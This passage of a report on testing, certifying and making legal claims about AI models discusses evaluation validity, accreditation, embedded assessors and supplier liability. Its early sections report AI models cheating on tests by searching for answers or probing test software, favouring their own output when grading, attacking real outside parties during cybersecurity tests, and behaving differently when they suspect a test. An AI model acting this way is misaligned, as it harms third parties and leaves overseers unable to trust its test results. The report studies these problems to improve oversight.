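The gap was larger for the next pair of models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the benchmark index. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. The index scores gave customers little basis for choosing between the two leaders, even though the choice would have mattered for work like Epoch's.

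Another test of professional work ranks the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, although they consider it bad at software engineering. They built the tasks with 14 specialist partners and covered fields, from chip design to law, where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable. Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation whose staff did the grading, and some of the criteria, such as matching the house style for graphics, would matter little elsewhere. The two tests measure different work, so neither ranking is wrong, and a supplier could fairly declare its model's score on either. A claim that a model is "best at professional work" would need much more evidence than both tests together provide.

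Hong also found that the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. This is a reason for caution about any test graded by an AI model, especially if the model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model.

A score sometimes fails to measure the intended skill because the model cheated. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has seen models search the internet for solutions or probe the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not try this consistently more or less often, and UK AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability. Suppliers therefore need someone to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones.

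### Models that recognise a test

All the problems so far would arise with an ordinary piece of software, at least in some form. A charger, though, does not behave differently because it is in a laboratory, and an AI model might. (A car can, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed, but there engineers had written the software to do it.)

During UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who were not involved in the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finds unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted.

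*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an isolated event by placing eight recent models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%.

That enormous apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the later Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published rates do not show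 how much each contributes.

A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do if it believed they were real. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results were fabricated, so its rate in real work could be quite different. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. The original incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real.

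They also found that asking a model about its behavior is a poor substitute for observing that behavior. Mythos 5 often took actions that it described as harmful to real people when asked about them separately. A supplier that based a safety claim on a model's answers to a questionnaire could therefore learn little about how the model acts during a long task, even if the answers were excellent.

More trials would not solve this problem, because if V is more careful when it detects signs of a test, 300,000 trials without a failure limit its failure rate in tests but leave its failure rate in use unknown. The phishing test is probably less affected than the cybersecurity scenarios were, because a single request for a phishing message looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a fraudster, while long tasks contain many more clues. But this is uncertain because, as NAAIMES points out,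 a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What a test report should state

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 is the network's first. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the guidance is the closest thing to an international consensus on the subject. It is voluntary, sets no pass marks, and mostly covers automated capability tests that use existing questions.

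Its scope excludes refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it does not cover the phishing test for version V. Most of the recommended contents would still suit that test well. The entries below are invented.

| What the report should state | Entry for version V |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and a precise definition of what the test measures | Share of English requests for a ready-to-send phishing message that V fulfils |
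| Model version, provider and settings | Fingerprint of V, the company's own servers, randomness setting and reasoning effort |
| Safeguards, and any attempts to get around them | Filters off, no jailbreaks |
| Test items and how the evaluator divided them | 300 requests held back at random from a bank of 1,000 |
| Attempts per item and how they combine into a score | One attempt per request, all weighted equally |
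| Grader, and how well it agrees with people | An AI grader, with two people reading a random 100 answers |
| Changes made along the way | Two earlier versions of the scoring rule, with reasons for each change |
| Uncertainty | No harmful answers, 95% upper limit of 0.99% |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | Found in 4 of 300 transcripts |

The evaluator should also keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, together with the version of the test code. An average alone is not enough for NAAIMES, because hardly any of the problems described above would show up in it.

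ISED would add any relationship between the evaluator and the developer. For version V, that entry would disclose that they are the same company. Whether someone else should run the test is a question about assessors rather than statistics. ISED would also have the evaluator state what kind of use the result covers. A figure for someone who asks once is of little help to a bank worried about people who ask hundreds of times.

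According to NAAIMES, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Test recognition most threatens external validity, which means that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. That is sensible given what happened in July, but guidance on refusal tests and on interpretation would be more useful to anyone drafting a declaration.

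### How strongly a supplier can word its claims

A test can support some claims about V almost without qualification, while for others the supplier should report what happened and stop there.

| Claim about V | Evidence needed | Strongest fair wording |
|---|---|---|
| It has an ability | One success that somebody has checked | V can do this task under these conditions |
| It reached a score | A complete log of the run | V answered 350 of these 500 questions correctly |
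| It would do as well on similar questions | The same score on a random sample of unseen questions | V answers 66–74% of questions of this kind correctly, with 95% confidence |
| It lacks an ability | Serious elicitation with safeguards off | Testers with these methods and this budget did not get V to do the task |
| It rarely complies with a class of requests | A random sample and a checked grader | V complies with at most 1% of the requests in this bank under conditions C, with 95% confidence |
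| It behaves well in long unsupervised tasks | Realistic runs, with transcripts | V misbehaved in this many runs and showed signs of suspecting a test in this many |
| It is safe | No test is enough | None |

The capability claims near the top are the strongest, and they are the ones suppliers have a commercial reason to make. Buyers and regulators worried about harm mostly want the claims further down. A supplier may be able to strengthen the claim that V lacks an ability by showing that V fails at an easier step the dangerous task requires, since such a step is usually simpler to test thoroughly. But if V later becomes able to do that step, for instance through better tools, the whole argument fails.

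Example Models should therefore rewrite Specification 7 before anybody signs the declaration. The new requirement would specify the grader and the number of attempts, refer to the request bank instead of all of T, and set the sample size and confidence level in advance. The company could add its reasons for thinking that the bank resembles T, presented as an argument for readers to judge. The resulting claim would be narrower than "V rarely helps with phishing", but an outsider with access to the bank and the same version of V could repeat the test and check whether the company was right.

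## Accredited testing, certification and outside assessors

Example Models could hire a laboratory to repeat its phishing test on version V. Customers would have some reason to trust the laboratory's result more than the company's own, because the laboratory might be better at testing and would have less to gain from a good score. Accreditation mostly addresses the laboratory's competence and does much less about incentives, which are central to the argument over who should test AI models.

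### What a laboratory has to show

Testing laboratories seek accreditation under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory chooses which tests to include, and the accreditation body examines its staff, methods, equipment and management system, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from the American accreditation body IAS. A manufacturer's in-house laboratory can be accredited, but its tests of the manufacturer's own products are still first-party tests.

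The table shows what six of the standard's main demands mean for a charger and what they would probably mean for V.

| Demand | Testing the charger's radio noise | Testing V for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Validated method | A published method that many laboratories use | Evidence that the requests, settings and grader give the right answer for models whose behaviour is already known |
| Stated uncertainty | A margin in decibels | Margins for the choice of requests and for grading errors |
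| Traceability | Instruments calibrated through a chain that ends at a national standard | A reference set of answers that experts have already graded |
| Comparison between laboratories | Several laboratories measure the same charger | Several laboratories test the same model or grade the same answers |
| Impartiality | Protection against pressure from the customer | The same |
| Defined scope | The accreditation schedule lists this measurement | The schedule lists this kind of model test |

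Validation would probably help most. A laboratory could validate its grader by mixing in answers that experts had already classified and counting the grader's mistakes. The automated graders that Riegler and colleagues used on Claude Sonnet 4 could not all have passed such a check, since they disagreed so widely about the same attacks. A test meant to show that a model lacks an ability is harder to validate, but a laboratory could train a model to hide an ability and see whether its testers find it. Validation also goes out of date. A new model might write harmful answers in a form that the grader was not validated on, and fraudsters might invent a jailbreak that the method does not include.

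When a laboratory states that something passes or fails, ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to document its *decision rule*, which is how it accounts for uncertainty. If V complies with 5 of 1,000 requests, it passes the 1% requirement under a rule that uses the observed rate but narrowly fails under one that uses the 95% upper limit. Both rules are allowed, so a customer who sees only the word "pass" can't tell which one the laboratory used.

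Traceability is the requirement that fits language models worst. The laboratory can trace the charger's result through calibrated instruments to a national standard, but there is no standard unit of harmfulness. Where no suitable unit exists, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts other references, such as the samples of known composition that chemists use to check their methods. The equivalent for V would be a set of answers with agreed grades. Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, a page from the French accreditation body, lists separate standards for accrediting producers of reference materials and organisers of comparisons between laboratories, so the necessary institutions exist. The experts would still have to agree on the grades, including for awkward cases like the stern reminder from a bank.

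Comparing laboratories would also need care. If V's true rate were 0.5% and each laboratory sent it 300 requests, their counts of harmful answers would usually range from zero to four by chance alone, and a laboratory with a bad grader could easily go unnoticed. It would be better to give every laboratory the same few hundred stored answers from a model that complies often, so that any disagreement would have to come from the grading.

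Buyers are most likely to be misled about scope, because the certificate itself may not list the tests. UKAS, the British accreditation body, lists them in a separate schedule.

It is unclear how many laboratories, if any, are accredited to test whether a language model complies with harmful requests. There is no single worldwide register, so a buyer has to search the lists of accreditation bodies such as UKAS and Cofrac in Europe, ANAB and A2LA in the United States, the Singapore Accreditation Council, CNAS in China and KOLAS in Korea. If a laboratory advertises that it is "accredited for AI", the buyer should ask for its accreditation schedule and check whether it lists the test.

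### What a certificate covers

AI companies can already buy several kinds of outside assurance, but the accreditation behind them often covers something other than what the customer wants to know.

| Service | What the assessor examines | What it shows about V |
|---|---|---|
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | That V's developer has a management system, not how V behaves |
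| Assessment of a biometric system under the EU AI Act | One system with a defined use | Nothing, unless somebody builds such a system on V |
| Performance test of an adapted language model | The outputs of one customer's product | How V performs in that product, if the customer publishes the results |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the most developed system of oversight. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, and accreditation bodies check them. But these checks all concern the management system, so UKAS could accredit a certifier, and that certifier could certify Example Models, without anyone sending V a prompt.

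*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) makes the same point about robots and self-driving cars. It breaks the standard down into 159 audit questions and applies them to an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Almost 90% of the audit findings conformed, but only 34.3% of those reached the level the paper counts as high assurance. Under other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These figures don't measure how real certified companies perform, but they show how a company could pass most of the audit questions with practices that are too weak for a dangerous product.

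The certificate still has some value, because a company with clear responsibilities and good records is more likely to notice a problem with V and to know who should fix it. Customers should treat the certificate as evidence about the company.

EN 18286 is also a quality management standard, but it is closer to product law. It sets out how suppliers of high-risk systems can build the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. BSI, the British standards body, published the UK edition in July 2026. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says the standard provides a presumption of conformity, but does not mention a citation in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption depends on that citation, so a supplier should check for it before relying on the standard.

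Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk biometric system can assess it without an outside body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. For most other high-risk uses, including CV sorting, the supplier does its own assessment whether or not it has applied them.

To prepare for the biometric work, BSI has obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body, Sims reports in *BSI secures accreditation to assess high-risk AI biometric systems*. The accreditation covers three types of system: those that identify people at a distance, those that infer emotions, and those that sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits. The second type would include software like RIOT's, which reads emotions from faces. Biometric systems like these have a narrow job and a short list of possible outputs, so they are much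 easier to assess than V. An accredited body can carry out the Act's assessments only after a national authority has notified it to the Commission.

BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* also offers independent testing of a customer's adapted model against "defined, measurable criteria", and promises to help the customer show that the system is fit for purpose. That promise is more reasonable for an adapted model than for V, because the customer knows what the product is for. The only accreditation BSI mentions is for certifying management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, which does not cover these tests. BSI may well do them competently, but the buyer has to judge that from the methods and the report.

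Services like these are multiplying. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) links BSI's October launch to growing demand for independent testing. The British government has encouraged the industry partly for economic reasons. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap estimates that the whole market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. A large market would give suppliers more choice of assessor, which helps keep prices down but does not necessarily make assessments more honest.

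### Assessors inside the companies

A laboratory normally tests a finished sample that the customer sends in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough for the most advanced AI models. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

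In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that they have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

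A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a set scope of work. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
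|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first large assessment | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None for that assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
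| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Right to disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes |

Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

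The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because Apollo's main argument for embedded assessors is the risk that models pose before release. The committee will see those results, but customers and other researchers will not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use to find out whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

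OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which finds the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. No law forced either company to let outsiders in, so both could stop doing so.

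METR's work at Anthropic gives the best evidence so far of what embedded assessors can do. From August to October 2026, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on matters such as computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used this evidence to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A customer testing the models through the online service could not have collected most of it.

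METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR probably would not have published this finding if it wanted only to please Anthropic.

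However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting evidence without saying so. But METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations, which gives outside readers more reason to want to see it.

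Smaller edits can matter too. Before METR published a 2025 post about its testing of an open model, OpenAI reviewed the text. METR (2025) reports that the conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between an early draft of a paper and the published version. Those differences might have helped readers see how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice.

The embedded assessors are hard to place in ISO/IEC's categories. They write their own conclusions, like a third party, but the company decides what they can see. METR explained in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. If Example Models cited this kind of work in the file behind its declaration, it should call the work an outside assessment and include the terms of access along with the findings.

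### The argument over who should test

Arnold and colleagues, who proposed FactSheets, were wary of compulsory outside testing. They argued that precise specifications could make it unnecessary, and that requirements imposed too early might stifle a young industry. The charger example supports the first argument. The FCC can let the maker do the measurements because the limit and the method are exact, and because a competitor or the FCC itself can buy a charger and repeat the test, which makes it risky for the maker to lie about the results.

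For AI models, the argument holds only to the extent that the specification is precise and outsiders can repeat the test. The rewritten Specification 7 might qualify if the company gave outsiders access to V and the request bank. Most claims about dangerous abilities don't qualify, because they depend on how hard the testers tried and how the company interpreted mixed results. The authors mostly worked for IBM, which sells AI services, but their worry about cost is reasonable. An outside assessment that a large developer would hardly notice could be a heavy burden for a company with ten employees.

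TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a joint white paper from Germany's testing industry, calls for independent testing and an internationally binding safety framework. In a press release, TÜV-Verband asks that independent bodies test powerful models before they reach the market. Its members would profit from such a rule, so their support is not strong evidence that it would work. Certifiers can also fail badly, as the litigation over French breast implants showed.

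The better argument for outside testing is that a supplier testing its own model chooses the requests, the settings, the grader and when to stop. Hiring an outside tester solves this only if the tester makes those choices. Otherwise the supplier can still decide the conditions, and can hire a different tester next year if it dislikes the result.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that much of this debate is premature. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity. The essay argues that companies' safety claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that the methods for measuring this risk are not settled. In Cotra's view, the field first needs much more published evidence, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones.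 That seems right for the largest risks, but it is less convincing for a narrow claim like the one about V, which somebody could verify now.

Cotra's standard is also hard to meet, as METR's redacted report showed six weeks later. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a partial remedy for one kind of secrecy, a secure computation that lets an evaluator run a test without showing the developer the questions. The computation for one biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute. If Example Models accepted this kind of test, the laboratory could keep its phishing requests secret and the company could not train V to refuse them. Readers would still have to trust the laboratory's choice of questions.

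Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. An accredited laboratory would be good at running repeatable tests, while METR and Apollo have more experience of the strange ways in which advanced models can fail. A good assessment of V's developer might use both kinds of assessor.

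### What happened when auditors' pay changed

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The plants had to submit regular pollution audits to the state regulator, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

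About half of the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff went back to measure the pollution again for a random sample of readings.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their reports were.

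Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a falsified reading helps the customer most. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

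Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the problem was not a lack of skill, and that checking auditors' competence more strictly would have done little. Accreditation alone may therefore not be enough to make AI testing trustworthy. The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

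The parallel with AI is closest for commercial testing, where a supplier chooses and pays the testing firm and hopes for a result below a threshold. The White House Accord has the same weakness because companies hire their own auditors. The parallel is looser for the embedded assessors. METR took no payment for its assessment at Anthropic and Transluce takes none for its pilot, but both need the companies' permission to continue. An assessor might soften a report to keep its access, as an auditor might to keep a client. The Gujarat trial did not test whether this happens, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against it.

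Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, so the researchers could assign auditors to plants at random. But only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Random assignment from such a short list would change little, and might give a difficult job to an assessor without the right expertise.

Repeat measurement should transfer better. The file that holds V's parameters does not change, whereas a chimney's emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor can always blame a discrepancy on the weather or the shift. A regulator with the file's fingerprint could have a second laboratory run the phishing test on exactly the same model, or just regrade a random sample of the stored answers. This would be fairly cheap, and the first laboratory would know that it might happen. It would work much less well for a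 judgement such as whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, because two assessors could disagree without either having done anything wrong.

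## The supplier's liability for what it declares

Suppose Example Models signs a declaration that "V complies with at most 1% of the requests in our request bank under conditions C", or one that just says "V is safe". The company believes what it signs, but V complies with 5% of the requests. An email company has built a writing assistant on V. Fraudsters use the assistant for phishing, and the email company loses customers and wants compensation.

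Its chances depend heavily on which sentence Example Models signed. They also depend on the legal route, because a supplier is liable only for lies under some laws, but also for honest mistakes under others. The table is a rough guide to US law, except where it mentions the EU, and details vary by state.

| Route | Who uses it | Does it catch an honest mistake? | "At most 1%" | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
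| Express warranty | Buyers | Yes | Strong, if the sentence is part of the deal | Often dismissed as opinion |
| Fraud | People who relied on the statement | No | Possible if the company's own tests contradict it | Possible if the company privately believed otherwise |
| Negligent misrepresentation | People who relied on the statement | Only a careless one | Depends on how well the company tested | Weak |
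| Consumer protection law | Mainly regulators and attorneys general | Yes | Strong | Several states are now trying it |
| EU product liability | Injured people | Yes | Rarely relevant | Can raise the level of safety people may expect |
| Securities law | Investors and the SEC | Sometimes | Possible if investors cared about the figure | Often too vague |
| False statements to government | Prosecutors and whistleblowers | No | Strong if the company knew | Weak |
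| Fines under AI laws | California, the European Commission | Only a careless one | Depends on the subject and the recipient | The same |

### Breach of warranty

Nearly every US state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods. Under the Code, a seller gives an *express warranty* by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. If the goods don't match the statement, the buyer can recover the difference in value, however careful and honest the seller was. A declaration of conformity can easily become a warranty if the contract refers to it.

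The email company could prove its case on the 1% sentence with a fairly small test. Suppose it drew 300 requests at random from the bank and V complied with 15 of them. Example Models could not plausibly blame chance, because a model that met the limit would do that badly less than once in a million tests. If Example Models had added "with 95% confidence", it might have a defence, arguing that it had promised only a sound test and that sound tests are sometimes wrong. A buyer who wants a guarantee about the model should ask for a sentence without those words and let the supplier decide how much margin it needs.

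"V is safe" is much harder to enforce. Under the Code, a seller's opinion or commendation does not create a warranty, and courts often treat general praise as *puffery*, sales talk that no sensible buyer would rely on. "Safe" can be more than puffery, particularly if the seller knew of a specific danger. But the email company would have to persuade the court both that the word covered phishing and that 5% was too much.

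A court will ignore a general disclaimer that cannot reasonably be reconciled with a specific promise in the same contract. But the seller can limit its liability in other ways. The contract can state that it contains the whole agreement, which may exclude a declaration on the supplier's website. It can also cap damages, for example at the fees paid over the previous year, and courts usually enforce such caps between companies. The email company might win and recover very little, so before it signs, it should get the declaration into the contract and negotiate the cap.

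It is also unclear whether access to an online model is a sale of goods. Courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but less consistently to online services. The distinction probably matters little if the declaration is in the contract, since ordinary contract law also enforces specific promises.

### Misrepresentation

A buyer without a useful contract can sue over the statement itself. To prove fraud, the buyer generally has to show that the supplier made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, meant the buyer to rely on it, and caused a loss when the buyer reasonably did so. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but if Example Models had run ten tests and published only the clean one, the other nine would be good evidence that its false statement wasn't an honest mistake.

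Negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness, although many states limit who can sue and what losses they can recover. The 5% rate would help the email company show carelessness. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers to 300 random requests in only about one in five million tests, so if Example Models relied on such a result, luck almost certainly doesn't explain it. Its grader may have missed most of the harmful answers, or the company may have tested a different version from the one it sold. A careful supplier would probably have caught either problem.

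If the supplier was honest and careful, the buyer may still be able to cancel the contract because of a material misstatement, but the buyer usually can't recover damages for customers it lost.

A supplier can also commit fraud by saying that it considers V "safe" while its staff are telling management the opposite. The buyer would need internal documents to prove this, and usually has to sue to get them. With the 1% sentence, the buyer can test the model before deciding whether to sue.

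### Measured claims before regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency in the United States, does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive or that a customer relied on its claim. A supplier also breaks the law if it makes a claim without a reasonable basis, even if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, concerned a tool for detecting AI-written text, which Workado advertised as 98.3% accurate. The figure came from a real test, but Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

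The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and put the results online. Its best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC called this barely better than a coin toss, which is a little unfair because the 53.2% excludes human writing. If both figures come from the same test, the model must have done considerably better on human writing to reach 74.5% overall. Either way, the 98.3% figure was wrong for the text that customers were submitting.

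Workado's mistake was to leave out the test conditions. If it had advertised "98.3% on research abstracts, half of them by ChatGPT", the claim would have been accurate, but few marketers would have paid $49 a month for the product. Example Models would make the same mistake if it advertised the 1% figure without conditions C.

The FTC's final order lasts 20 years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and did not have to pay anything. It may not make claims about the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, which it needs each time it repeats a claim and not just the first time. It has to keep:

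- the test protocols and the reasons for choosing the methods and metrics
- the test data and where they came from
- records of how it kept training data out of the tests
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results
- any tests or complaints that call the claim into question.

This list is close to the supporting file in ISO/IEC 17050-2, though stricter on some points. An AI supplier would be wise to keep these records before any regulator asks for them. The last item is particularly useful because it makes it hard for a supplier to report one good test result and omit nine bad ones.

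Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The agency declined, saying the duty to have and keep evidence already dealt with the problem. The FTC's summary of the draft order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a duty to post a statement of the evidence on Workado's website, but the final order does not include that duty. Customers therefore still have to trust that the evidence exists, unless the FTC asks to see it. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but breaking an order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

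### "Zero bias" and "cannot be fooled"

IntelliVision, a facial recognition software company, made broader claims. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, it advertised "zero gender or racial bias", an anti-spoofing system that photos and videos could not fool, training on millions of faces, and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

The claims about accuracy and training were easy to check. NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms, and in December 2023 they were not among the 100 best on one standard measure, how often the software fails to recognise the same person in two pictures. The company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. The FTC charged these two claims as false. It charged the claims about bias and spoofing as false or unsubstantiated, so it could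 proceed without proving exactly how biased or how easily fooled the software was. Insufficient testing was enough to challenge the claim that the software could not be fooled.

The word "bias" posed a further problem because people disagree about what it means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to choose a definition. IntelliVision could have specified one but did not, so in Ferguson's view it had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations" that consumers might give the claim. One of those interpretations was that the software's error rates were equal across race and sex, which they were not.

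If courts and regulators apply this reasoning to "safe", the vague sentence becomes much riskier for Example Models. A reasonable customer might take it to mean that V rarely helps criminals, gives sound medical advice, or won't delete files by accident, and the company would need evidence for each claim. Ferguson's statement is one commissioner's view and does not bind courts. But it relies on FTC policy statements from 1984, and Ferguson was the agency's chairman by the time of the Workado case.

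The final order against IntelliVision also lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The company sold the software mainly to manufacturers and large users, so suppliers should not assume that consumer protection law protects only households.

### An error rate of one in 100,000

The claim most like the one about V came from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false or misleading output.

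The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and considered the figures likely inaccurate. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed not to make misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and to disclose known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses of its products (Rangel 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). The company must also either explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

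Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it strongly believed its hallucination rate was accurate. It added that the agreement ends after five years and that the state can rescind it after one. The settlement did not establish the true rate, so it is weak evidence that Pieces misled anybody.

It still illustrates how hard such a claim is to support. Someone would have to check about 300,000 notes without finding a severe error, and hospital notes take much longer to check than phishing messages. Pieces had plenty of notes to check, since Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, the claim allowed for about 54 severe errors in that total. But a rate per summary is very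 different from a rate per sentence, and someone has to decide which errors are "severe". Requiring Pieces to explain its metrics was therefore a sensible remedy.

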